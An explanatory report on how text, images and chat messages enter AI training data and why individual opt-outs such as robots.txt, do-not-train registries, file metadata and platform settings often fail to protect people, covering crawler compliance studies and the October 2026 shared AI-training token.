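# Why individual opt-outs from AI training data may not protect anyone

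## How do work and personal data get into training sets, and where can people object?

The developers of AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude collect text, images, audio and video, much of it from the public web, and train the models on it until they predict it well. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, both report more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and more than a billion images.

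Much of this data is somebody's work, and some of it is about somebody. A novelist, a newspaper or a person with an old blog may not want it used for training, and developers mostly offer them an opt-out. Here, "collector" means anyone who gathers data for training, whether an AI developer, a dataset maker, a web archive or a scraping firm. An opt-out rule lets a collector use data unless the person concerned objects, while an opt-in rule requires that person's agreement first. The rules differ only for people who do nothing, whose data can be used under an opt-out rule but not under an opt-in rule.

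### A photograph and a chat message

Suppose a photographer posts a captioned picture of a lighthouse on her own website. The page is an HTML file that contains the caption and a link to the picture, but not the picture itself. According to *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*, an explainer from Spawning, a company that runs a registry of opt-outs, the HTML is usually then copied by a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically and in bulk. The photographer can object at this stage through robots.txt, a text file at the root of her site that lists which pages named crawlers should not fetch. A crawler that respects robots.txt reads it before fetching pages.

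The copied page goes into an archive. A dataset maker then searches the archive for image links and captions, removes duplicates and poor entries, and publishes the rest as a list. LAION-5B, an open dataset from 2022, is one such list, with about 5.8 billion rows. Each row has an image address, a caption and a few scores, such as the probability that the image carries a watermark. No column records the page where the link appeared, so the photographer's name and licence terms are lost unless the caption includes them.

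Anyone who wants to train an image model can use a scraper to download each file on the list directly from the server that holds it, possibly years after the crawl. The scraper does not need to revisit the lighthouse page and usually does not read robots.txt, so it misses any refusal the photographer has added since the crawl. If a travel blog had reposted her picture, the list may also contain the blog's address for it. For that copy, the blog's robots.txt governed the crawl, not hers.

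Text reaches training sets in fewer steps, because the archived HTML already contains it. A developer can train a language model on the archived page without contacting the site.

Filtering and training come last. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes filters for hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information. The remaining data trains the model, which is essentially a large set of numbers called weights. The training program gives the model a piece of the data, checks its prediction and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next one. OpenAI says the finished model keeps no copies of the sentences or images it processed, though the company also removes duplicates from the data to make a model less likely to repeat them.

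A chat message skips most of these steps. When a tenant asks ChatGPT for help with a letter to his landlord, he sends the message directly to OpenAI, so no crawler fetches it and robots.txt doesn't apply. OpenAI reserves the right to train on what individuals type into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs. If the tenant has left training on, his message may pass through filters meant to reduce personal information and then, like the photographer's caption, slightly change the model's weights.

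When Meta began training on its European users' public posts in May 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority warned in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that current technology offers no way to remove the influence of training data from a model, so an objection affects only future training.

### Common Crawl

In cases like the photographer's, the archive often belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007 that copies the public web and gives the copies away. The archive holds more than 300 billion pages. A single two-week crawl collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Baack, in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), judged that Common Crawl had arguably become a foundational building block for large language models.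 OpenAI and Anthropic both list it among the sources of their 2026 models.

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, honours robots.txt, according to the organisation. A site owner who blocks it today should stay out of the next archive, but the earlier ones remain. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025), who directs Common Crawl, explained that the archive files cannot change after publication without breaking. He had already told a reporter for *The Atlantic* of the file format, "You can't delete anything from it," as quoted in PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. Skrenta was responding to an article in *The Atlantic* that accused Common Crawl of lying to publishers about removals, which he denies.

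Some people have already downloaded the data. In September 2025 Common Crawl published a list of all the legal opt-out requests it had received, because many of its users did not know about them (Common Crawl, 2025). Those users can choose whether to act on it. Some publishers have since asked for more. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports on a letter from digital news publishers in the United States.

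### The routes into a training set

Common Crawl is one of several routes into training sets. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began in August 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template for this summary has separate headings for public datasets, private datasets, scraped data, user data and synthetic data (material that other AI models generate). The summaries give little detail, but they show the main routes that developers acknowledge. The template has no heading for pirated libraries, whose use came to light through lawsuits.

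| Route | Examples | What a person can use to object |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own crawler | GPTBot (OpenAI), ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | A robots.txt line, on a site the person controls |
| Common Crawl | Web text in GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | A robots.txt line for CCBot, or a legal request; both work for later crawls |
| Other datasets and scraping firms | Image-and-caption lists, private collections | A registry entry, if the developer checks the registry |
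| Licences | A publisher's archive | Only whatever say the author's contract with the publisher allows |
| The developer's own users | Chats, public Facebook and Instagram posts | A platform setting or an objection form |
| Pirated libraries | Books from sites such as Library Genesis | No opt-out; authors have gone to court |

Blocking one crawler can sometimes keep a site's pages out of training data that another crawler collected. OpenAI says it takes steps to apply robots.txt rules for GPTBot to public web datasets too, when it has those rules for the domains in the dataset. A site that blocks GPTBot but not Common Crawl's CCBot might therefore still keep its pages out of an OpenAI model. Anthropic's description of ClaudeBot mentions no such check on Common Crawl's text. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Muse Spark, names no opt-out protocol and refers readers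 to a web page about Meta's crawlers. Meta has also not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits signatories to respect opt-outs.

The private datasets are even harder to object to, because a photographer cannot ask for her work to be removed from a collection she has never heard of. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all report using private datasets, but none of them names any.

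Licensing is the only route that requires consent first, since a rightsholder has to sign before handing over the material. But a publisher may sign on behalf of thousands of writers. Licences also do not necessarily replace scraping. OpenAI states that it does not pursue partnerships solely for access to publicly available data, and its partnerships may instead bring in material such as private archives.

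### Training and retrieval

A page can also end up in a chatbot's answer without entering any training set. When someone asks about this morning's news, the system can fetch a few pages, add their text to the question and write an answer from both, without changing the model's weights. This is called retrieval, and many opt-outs treat it separately from training.

OpenAI runs different bots for different purposes. GPTBot collects pages that may go into training, while OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search results. A site can block GPTBot and still allow OAI-SearchBot. ChatGPT-User visits a page when a user's question calls for it. OpenAI cautions that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to these visits because a user started them. ChatGPT may therefore still summarise articles from a newspaper that blocks only GPTBot.

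According to Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), its Google-Extended control covers both the training of Gemini models and "grounding" in Gemini Apps, which means basing an answer on retrieved material. A publisher who uses the control therefore refuses both.

Site owners also differ in what they refuse. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million reachable websites in five central European countries. Of the Czech sites that opted out, 93% refused only training. In Poland, Hungary and Germany the share was 45% to 75%, because many sites there also block AI search and assistant crawlers.

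### Kinds of opt-out, and the alternative

The available opt-outs fall into three types. The most common on websites is the preference signal, a machine-readable statement of what others may do with content, such as a line in a robots.txt file or a tag in a page's code. Crawlers can ignore a signal, but in the EU it can have legal weight. EU copyright law allows automated analysis of lawfully accessible works unless the rightholder has reserved that use, and the AI Act requires developers to identify and respect such reservations.

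A do-not-train registry lists works or web addresses whose owners refuse training. Collectors can check it before they use a dataset. Spawning designed its registry for use when a scraper downloads the image files, the stage at which robots.txt did not protect the photographer. But the registry identifies images by address, so she would need separate entries for her own copy and the travel blog's.

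Platform settings are switches in a user's account that control whether the service may train on that user's content or conversations. They apply to data the company already holds, and each one binds only the company that offers it.

Each of these options requires the person objecting to learn that it exists, find it, and use it again for the next crawler or account. A collector-side limit, by contrast, is a duty, ban, price or penalty that binds the collector whether or not anyone objects. The EU's requirement that companies such as OpenAI publish a summary of their training data is a mild example. A ban on using pirated books would be a stronger one.

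### What an opt-out needs in order to protect someone

Four conditions have to hold before the photographer or the tenant can rely on an opt-out. The following sections test them one by one.

1. Somebody has set it. Lawenda found an opt-out on 0.70% of the listed German sites and 3.82% of the Czech ones, and on the Czech list the default of a platform or hosting firm accounted for 78% of them.

2. It reaches every copy and every route. The photographer's robots.txt does not cover the travel blog, and the tenant's account setting does not cover what he once wrote on a public forum. Old copies count too. OpenAI dates the crawled data behind GPT-6 Astra from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed and ten years before it gave site owners the name GPTBot to block.

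3. The collector obeys it. OpenAI describes its crawler as "designed to respect" robots.txt, and Anthropic promises the same for ClaudeBot "where appropriate". Those are statements of policy about the companies' own bots, and they do not bind a scraping firm that sells data to someone else.

4. Someone can detect a breach and penalise it. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 training summaries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most did not say which version of Common Crawl they had used. By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* counted 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one and had none. The EU's AI Office is investigating, and fines are possible. For now the photographer has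 no practical way to look up whether her lighthouse is in a given model's training data.

The last condition, that breaches can be detected and penalized, does not always have to be met. If a collector honors an opt-out voluntarily, the person who opted out benefits even if nobody could have caught a breach. Detection and penalties matter for collectors that would rather take the data, and outsiders who see only the published summaries have trouble telling which collectors those are.

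## What does robots.txt tell AI crawlers, and do they obey it?

Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed robots.txt in 1994, when search robots were overloading web servers. Following it was an informal custom among crawler operators until September 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, issued it as RFC 9309, the Robots Exclusion Protocol. The standard sets out how a crawler should read the file and warns that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler that never opens robots.txt gets the same pages as one that does, unless the site owner also blocks bots at the network level.

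### Reading the file

Suppose the photographer with the lighthouse picture puts this file at the root of her site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/lighthouse.html
```

The file has two groups. Each group starts with one or more User-agent lines, which name crawlers, followed by rules about paths on the site. A crawler first looks for a group that names it. The first group names OpenAI's GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, and its rule "Disallow: /" applies to every page because every path begins with a slash.

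The file doesn't name Googlebot, the crawler for Google Search, so Googlebot follows the wildcard group, which is marked with an asterisk and applies to any crawler not named in the file. It should stay out of the drafts folder but may fetch the lighthouse page inside it, because the longer rule applies when two match the same address.

A crawler with its own group ignores the wildcard group. If the photographer added a group for Microsoft's Bingbot with a single rule about her shop pages, Bingbot could fetch her drafts, because only the wildcard group disallows them.

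If a start-up launches an AI crawler under a new name, that crawler also falls under the wildcard, so it is allowed to take everything except the drafts. The photographer can add the name once she hears of it, but the crawler may already have visited her site by then. She could put "Disallow: /" in the wildcard group instead, but that would also ask search engines to stay away, unless she wrote a separate group to allow each of them.

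Established companies also change their crawlers' names. *Websites Are Blocking the Wrong AI Scrapers* (Koebler, 2024), a 404 Media article, described hundreds of sites that blocked two old Anthropic names, "anthropic-ai" and "Claude-Web", but not ClaudeBot, the crawler Anthropic was actually running. That same month, ClaudeBot made about a million requests in a day to iFixit, a website of repair guides. Kyle Wiens, iFixit's chief executive, said the visits stopped after the company added ClaudeBot to its robots.txt. The change could not protect pages that ClaudeBot had already fetched.

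### Control names and other signals

A list of crawlers is also weak because one crawler can serve several purposes. Googlebot copies a page for search, and Google could train its Gemini models on the same copy. A publisher who disallowed Googlebot to prevent this would also drop out of Google's search results.

In 2023, Google introduced Google-Extended, a name that sites can put on the User-agent line to control what Google may do with pages its crawlers collect. Google has no crawler by that name. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) notes that, besides Gemini training and grounding in Gemini Apps, the control covers grounding in Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses that build on its models. Apple has a similar control, Applebot-Extended.

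Disallowing Google-Extended does not affect a site's place in Google Search or keep its content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers inside Search. Those answers have a separate opt-out in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners.

Other organisations have tried to describe uses directly instead of inventing a name for each company. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, introduced Content Signals in September 2025. A site owner adds a line such as this one to robots.txt:

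```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

The scheme has three categories. "Search" covers building an index and showing links and short excerpts, "ai-input" covers feeding a page to a model as it answers a question, and "ai-train" covers training. Leaving out a category, as this line does with "ai-input", neither grants nor refuses permission for it. The scheme also went to the IETF as a draft, *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), with an expiry date of 4 April 2026.

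Content Signals uses a new kind of line in robots.txt, and software normally skips lines it does not recognise. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's robots.txt reader drops unrecognised lines. So "ai-train=no" has an effect only at companies that have chosen to write software for it.

Publishers introduced the TDM (text and data mining) Reservation Protocol in 2022. It lets rightsholders reserve their text and data mining rights, as EU copyright law allows. Setting the "tdm-reservation" field to 1 reserves the rights, and the "tdm-policy" field can link to the owner's licensing terms. The owner can put these fields in a file at a fixed address on the site, in a tag inside a web page, or in the HTTP header, which is information a server sends with each file.

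The header could help the photographer because it arrives with the picture. Even a scraper that skips her robots.txt would receive her refusal, though its operator would still have to program it to check for it.

By 2026, site owners who wanted to be sure of refusing AI training had to state the refusal in several forms, and data collectors who wanted to respect refusals had to check several places. The IETF had set up the AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group to address the problem nearly two years before. Its participants have drafted a vocabulary for uses of content and a way to attach preferences about those uses to the content. The August 2026 version of *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) gives the example "Content-Usage: train-ai=n", which can go in a robots.txt group or an HTTP header. Like Cloudflare's line, it requires crawler operators to update their software.

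### The shared name of October 2026

On 22 October 2026, *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reported on a new Google video in which the company explained that robots.txt covers crawling, not how anyone uses the content afterwards. Eight days later, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would read refusals of AI training from robots.txt, all in the same format. Their announcements are based on a draft by Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic.

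Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, keeps the old grammar and puts the name of a use where the name of a crawler would normally go. The draft calls this name a policy token. Its example reads:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Here a company's press office refuses training on the whole site except for its press kit. As in ordinary crawler rules, the longest matching path applies. "Allow" usually lets a bot fetch a page, but in this group it expresses a preference in favour of training, according to the draft quoted in Rijo (2026), *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*.

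Because the draft adds no new kind of line, older software treats the group as rules for an unfamiliar bot and skips it. Some robots.txt readers match names loosely, and Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, explains that the double underscore makes them unlikely to mistake the token for a real crawler. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, sees compatibility with older software as the main advantage over the working group's own draft, since many crawlers already in use could read the token sooner.

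The draft uses the working group's definition of training, which is using a work to modify the learned parameters (weights) of a generative AI model. The definition doesn't cover fetching a page to answer someone's question, or ranking or classifying pages.

Kelley's draft forbids collectors from treating a wildcard group (`User-agent: *`) as a match for the AI-training token, however strict the group's rules are. A file without a group for that token expresses no preference about training. This includes every robots.txt file written before the proposal, even those that disallow all bots.

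The draft's rule that a wildcard doesn't match the token seems perverse for a site that has tried to shut everyone out, but the opposite rule would have caused trouble too. Site owners wrote their wildcard groups to manage crawling, not to state a position on AI. If the wildcard matched the token, a shop's "Disallow: /checkout/" would be read as refusing training on its checkout pages, and an "Allow: /" next to it would be read as permission to train on the rest. The draft's rule disadvantages owners who don't hear about the token, because the wildcard rules in their existing files won't count as a refusal.

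Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, reports an objection from Alex Springer, technical lead at SPUR, a publishers' coalition that works on standards. Springer reads the draft as permitting training unless a publisher opts out. A file without the token expresses no preference, which is not the same as consent, but a collector may still take it as permission.

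#### What it covers at each company

The same three lines will have different effects depending on who reads them.

| Company | When it will honour the token | What the token covers there |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | Training; grounding has a separate setting |
| Google | Early 2027 | Gemini training and grounding, unless the file also names Google-Extended |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months", as of 30 October 2026 | Training of generative foundation models; rules for GPTBot and its other bots stay in force |
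| Anthropic | No date; work has started | Training, as the draft defines it |

Google's version has the broadest effect. The company plans to treat a refusal through the shared token as a disallow for Google-Extended, according to the announcement reproduced in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026). A newspaper that wants only to refuse training may therefore disappear from the sources that Gemini Apps cites. It can prevent this with an explicit "Allow" group for Google-Extended, which Google will follow instead of the shared token. But Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse training and keep grounding, so the newspaper would seemingly have to let Google train on its work to stay in Gemini's answers.

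*Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) describes options that let a publisher refuse training but still allow Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, to cite its articles. A middle setting allows grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the grounding services it offers to third parties. Publishers can also set a training preference for a single page, which overrides robots.txt for that page.

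Since 2023 Microsoft has accepted two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs, but it will stop doing so on 1 March 2027. Sasson warns that the old tags can stop working sooner, because Microsoft will ignore all of them across a site once it detects either of the new preferences there. The new system allows grounding by default, so a site that adds a training refusal without also setting the grounding preference could lose a protection it already had.

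A robots.txt file can contradict itself, for example by refusing training through the token while allowing GPTBot. According to Sasson, OpenAI doesn't specify which rule wins in either its announcement or its crawler documentation. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises more detail when it implements the signal.

#### Whether Anthropic already honours it

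Reports disagree on whether Anthropic supports the token yet. *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content* (Owen, 2026) cites a report by *The Verge* that only Anthropic had adopted the token so far, and concludes that the company honours it today. Abu-Fadel writes that Anthropic is "rolling out support now". Sasson reports that it had announced nothing as of 30 October, and Kessler found a week later that none of the four companies had called its support live.

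The most direct evidence is Kelley's message presenting the draft to the working group's mailing list. Rijo quotes it as saying that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft". Kelley gave no date for when it would work, and also told the list that support across Anthropic's services would take time. A company can start building support well before its systems act on the signal, so the message does not establish that Anthropic honours the token. A site owner who wants to exclude ClaudeBot should keep the line that names it.

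#### A pledge without a standard

The token isn't an IETF standard. Kelley proposed it in a draft, which anyone can submit, and the IETF receives over a thousand drafts like it each year. This one expires on 3 May 2027 unless Kelley renews it. The working group has adopted two drafts of its own but had not considered Kelley's when Cooper wrote in early November. Cooper still expects that the token may become the usual way to refuse training, whatever the IETF decides, if the four companies read it and site owners start using it.

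Cooper also points out that Google and Microsoft, which run almost the entire web search market, did not offer a token that would let a site declare "search yes, training no" in one place. The working group had provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search, and the companies could have offered a token to match it. The group is still arguing over grounding and other uses of a page while a model is answering.

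No company outside the four has given the token comparable backing. Abu-Fadel reports that Meta has not committed to it, though a spokesperson said the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online publishers, called the token "window dressing" because the four have not promised to avoid material from third-party scrapers or Common Crawl. His criticism concerns the second condition for a working opt-out, that it covers every route by which companies obtain material. OpenAI already applies GPTBot rules to some public datasets and could do the same with the token, but it did not promise this in its announcement.

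A site can use the token to refuse training by companies whose crawlers it doesn't know about, as long as those companies take part. If a fifth developer joins next year, a site that has already written the group will not need to add anything. Kessler expects more sites to refuse training as a result, since refusing will take less work.

### Training crawlers mostly comply

All these signals work only if collectors act on them. Researchers can test whether crawlers obey the standard crawling rules in robots.txt by disallowing access to pages and recording which crawlers fetch them anyway.

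Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, used their own websites to test whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt. Most of the large companies' AI crawlers respected the file, though Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, was a clear exception. Most of the crawlers behind AI assistants did not respect it.

In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran a series of controlled experiments in which they changed their own institution's robots.txt and used its web logs to see how bots responded. The rules ranged from a request to slow down to a ban on crawling. Over 40 days, the researchers tracked 130 self-identified bots and many anonymous ones. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

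Part of that pattern may come from the rules themselves. A bot that visits once an hour complies with a request to wait 30 seconds between pages even if it never read the request, but it can comply with a complete ban only by staying away. Some of the apparent compliance with mild rules is therefore probably accidental. The result for strict rules is better evidence of whether bots obey, and people who refuse to have their work used for training need a strict rule.

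The two studies conflict less than they first seem to, because they covered different sets of bots. Kim and colleagues looked at bots of every sort, including search engines, marketing tools and scrapers. Liu and colleagues tested only AI crawlers and found better compliance among the big companies' data collectors. Neither study supports a general claim that AI companies ignore robots.txt, or that they obey it. A line in the file will probably keep GPTBot or ClaudeBot off a page. Given Bytespider's record, we can be much less confident that it will stop a crawler from a company with less to lose.

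Large developers have reasons to obey robots.txt. Their crawlers carry their names, publishers watch for them, and several of the companies have made public promises about robots.txt. A small scraping firm that sells data to developers has no such reputation to protect, and its data may end up in the private datasets that the large companies report using. So even if GPTBot obeys robots.txt, OpenAI may still train on pages that blocked it.

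### The exemption for user-triggered fetchers

Several AI companies say their user-triggered fetchers, the bots that open a page to answer a user's question, may not follow robots.txt. OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" to its fetcher, ChatGPT-User. Perplexity, an AI search engine, says its fetcher, Perplexity-User, "generally ignores" them because a user requested the page. Google and Meta say some of their fetchers may ignore them too.

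The companies argue that the fetcher acts on behalf of a person. Someone who opens a newspaper article in a browser does not check robots.txt first, and nobody expects the browser to. The Robots Exclusion Protocol arose to manage robots that follow links from page to page. On this view, an assistant that opens one page because its user asked about it is more like a browser than like Googlebot.

Publishers can fairly object that a reader with a browser sees the page's advertisements and invitation to subscribe, while a reader with an assistant may see only a summary. The user also may not have named the page. An assistant given a general question can choose several sites to open, which looks more like what a search engine does.

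Anthropic runs ClaudeBot for training, Claude-SearchBot for its search results, and Claude-User to fetch pages that a user's question calls for. It says in its help pages that all three obey robots.txt. A site owner can therefore block Claude-User by name, but Claude then can't read the page for someone who asks about it. Companies differ on whether robots.txt applies to fetchers like Claude-User, which is evidence that exempting them is a choice. Nothing technical prevents a fetcher from reading robots.txt before it opens a page.

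The exemption also makes the most widely quoted compliance figures harder to interpret. They come from TollBit, which sells bot controls to publishers and charges AI companies for access. TollBit's report on the first half of 2026 found that about 15% of identified AI page-fetchers reached disallowed addresses on European sites. TollBit has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt is not enough, but the figure deserves attention because the company has traffic data from many publishers that academic researchers lack.

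The 15% figure covers bots that fetch pages, often to answer a question, so it does not measure the share of training crawlers that break the rules. A bot whose operator openly exempts such visits from robots.txt ignores the publisher's wishes but follows its operator's stated policy. The page it fetches goes into an answer, and the visit alone is not evidence that the page also went into a training set.

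### Undeclared bots

The evidence so far concerns bots that identify themselves. A bot does this in the user-agent string, a short text sent with each request, but its operator can write anything there. A scraper can pose as an ordinary Chrome browser, or as Googlebot to get into sites that welcome search engines. Some companies publish the IP addresses their real bots use, which lets site owners detect impostors, but there is no comparable check for a scraper posing as an ordinary browser.

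Researchers can get around this with AI assistants by triggering the visit themselves. Lopez-Fonseca and colleagues (2026) have traced AI assistants, and Cloudflare ran a similar test in August 2025. It set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity answered with details from the pages. Cloudflare concluded that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, the company switched to an undeclared one that looked like Chrome on a Mac. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped.

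Perplexity disputed this, saying that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it and that its assistant acts for users and does not crawl. Cloudflare, like TollBit, sells protection against bots. But Perplexity's answers contained material from sites that had refused every bot, and misattributed traffic would not explain how that material got there. The ChatGPT result may also be out of date, because OpenAI's current wording would allow its fetcher to continue.

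Researchers can test whether an AI assistant obeys robots.txt by asking it to open a page and checking the server log for a visit. They can't test training crawlers this way, because nobody outside a company can make it collect a page for its next model. If a training crawler doesn't identify itself, the log may contain nothing that distinguishes its visits from a person's.

### What server logs cannot show

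A server log records each request's time, IP address, page and user-agent string. If the photographer's log shows GPTBot requesting a page she disallowed, from one of OpenAI's addresses, she has good evidence that something went wrong. But the crawler may have used an earlier copy of her file, since RFC 9309 lets crawlers store it, in most cases for up to 24 hours.

An empty log is harder to interpret, because GPTBot may have read her refusal and obeyed it, or may never have tried to crawl her site. Counting requests for robots.txt does not help much either. ScalePost, a firm that measures AI traffic for publishers, tracked about a billion requests in 30 days from crawlers that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI run, across more than 50 publisher properties. Only 0.15% were for robots.txt, according to Abu-Fadel. That is still about 1.5 million requests, or an average of up to a thousand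 a day for each property, and one reading of the file can cover thousands of pages. The low share therefore doesn't show that crawlers neglect the file, but the average could hide a particular bot that never reads it.

The server log doesn't show whether the collector trained a model on a page, used it for one answer or threw it away. It also doesn't show who later takes the page from Common Crawl or buys it from a scraping firm. Google-Extended doesn't even have a separate visit to look for in the log, because Googlebot visits whether or not a site blocks Google-Extended.

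The shared token will have the same drawback. It governs how a collector may use a page, not whether a crawler may fetch it, so a training crawler that respects it can still fetch everything, as Sasson notes. Suppose the photographer replaces her GPTBot line with the token and then finds GPTBot in her log. The log would look the same whether OpenAI trained on her lighthouse page or left it out of training as she asked. If she keeps the GPTBot line as well, any visit from GPTBot is still a breach she can see.

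## Can a do-not-train registry reach every copy of a work?

A photographer's robots.txt file doesn't cover a copy of her lighthouse photo on someone else's travel blog. Open Future (2024), a European think tank, calls this kind of opt-out location-based. Others include HTTP headers and page tags. Each covers only what is at a particular domain or web address, not copies elsewhere.

Other opt-outs are attached to the work itself. The photographer might write a refusal into the image file. Or a registry might hold a fingerprint of the picture, a short code that software computes from its content. Data collectors could then check their files against it.

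The best-known do-not-train registry, Spawning's, lists web addresses rather than the works themselves. Spawning concedes that nobody has an effective way to opt out every file that looks like a given one.

### How Spawning's registry works

Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* recommends listing works in three steps. The photographer first enters her domain at Have I Been Trained, Spawning's public website, and sends an email from an official address to prove that she owns the domain. This covers every media file on the domain, including those she adds later. It does not cover files that her pages display but another company hosts, such as a YouTube video or a picture on an image-delivery network.

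She then looks for copies elsewhere. Have I Been Trained lets her search the images linked in LAION-5B and select her own. She might find the travel blog's copy this way, but only if LAION-5B links to it. For other copies, she can use a browser extension to add a file to the registry from the page she is viewing, but she has to know where the copies are.

A site owner can use a file called ai.txt instead of registering the domain. It looks like robots.txt, but scrapers are supposed to read it just before they download a picture or video. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, found the file at only 4 of 502 publishers (*/ai.txt*). Spawning designed the format for artists too, so a count of news sites may understate its use.

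A developer who wants to respect the registry installs Data Diligence, a software package from Spawning, and obtains a key to Spawning's database. In Spawning's documentation, the developer gives the package a list of image addresses before downloading anything, so that registered addresses can be removed. The package also reads other signals, including HTTP headers. These arrive only with the file, so the host site still pays to send an image that the scraper will discard.

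Spawning has a good argument for checking at this late stage, since it catches refusals that owners added after the crawl. Returning to robots.txt for each of a billion links would take a lot of time and computing, while the registry can supply current refusals in large batches. A single package also spares small developers from writing software for every format that owners use. Spawning worried that the largest companies would otherwise run their own opt-outs, as Google and Meta had begun to do.

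The argument works best for image datasets, because each new use requires downloading the files again. A developer who trains on text from Common Crawl already has the words and can skip the download step, when the package would run. The package also wouldn't run for a company that kept the pictures from its last download, unless the company decided to check its old files.

#### Who agreed to check it

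Spawning's *ai.txt* names two partners: Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Open Future's *Spawning AI announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* reports that Stability AI promised to respect the registry when training Stable Diffusion 3.

By the deadline in March 2023, the registry covered 80 million images. The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* put that at about 3% of the more than two billion images in the LAION data that Stable Diffusion used. Spawning relied on partnerships with the portfolio site ArtStation and the picture agency Shutterstock to collect the refusals, so we can't tell from the total how many artists objected themselves. A promise from Stability AI also doesn't let an artist check whether her own entry had an effect.

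It is unclear how much of this still operates. *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, an entry in an online catalogue of data-licensing projects, lists the public website as "under maintenance", with its latest update in September 2025. The companion entry *Spawning Data Diligence* dates the package's last release to October 2024. A catalogue is weak evidence, and the database may still answer queries while the website is down, but artists couldn't use the site to add pictures during that time.

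### Refusals inside the file

An image file can hold text that viewers don't normally see, such as the camera model and the photographer's name. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* describes two ways to put a training preference there. One is a data-mining field, where a value from a fixed list shows whether the owner permits data mining. The other uses a manifest, which is a record of where a file came from and how people have edited it, made under an industry standard called C2PA. A manifest can include an entry about training and data mining. That entry can grant or refuse permission, so a collector has to read its contents.

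If the travel blogger downloads the lighthouse picture and reposts the same file, the refusal in its metadata goes with it, but many copies lose it. Spawning confirmed that X and Pinterest remove the C2PA manifest when someone posts a picture. A screenshot is a new file with none of the original's metadata. Plain text has no place for a metadata field, though an e-book file does.

Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who formerly led the audio team at Stability AI and now campaigns against unlicensed training, considers metadata useless for this reason. In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024), he argues for requiring developers to get permission first. The Disruptive Competition Project, a policy site that sides with the technology industry, also says metadata "can be altered, is routinely stripped, and cannot reliably reflect ownership". It wants the EU to rely on improved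 versions of established protocols instead. Since the two sides disagree about nearly everything else, they are probably right that metadata is unreliable.

A collector can't make up for this by reading the opt-out signals on a website, because owners use them unevenly. Of the 194 publishers in IPTC's survey that disallowed GPTBot in robots.txt, only 4% also had a TDM Reservation Protocol file, so software that checked only for that file would miss nearly all of them.

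### What one image dataset contained

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, examined how many such signals had ended up in CommonPool, a training dataset of 12.8 billion image links and captions that the DataComp project extracted from Common Crawl. They used the entries with English captions from two smaller releases of the dataset. In the smaller of the two, 4.8 million of those images could still be downloaded. The researchers also read the terms of service and robots.txt files of the 50 domains that supplied the most images, which together account for about 45% of the sample.

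| Signal | Images examined | Share with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice in the caption | 4.8 million | 0.22% |
| Copyright notice visible in the picture | 4.8 million | 0.09% |
| Copyright field filled in inside the file | 4.8 million | 2.27% |
| Watermark | 955, checked by hand | 11% |
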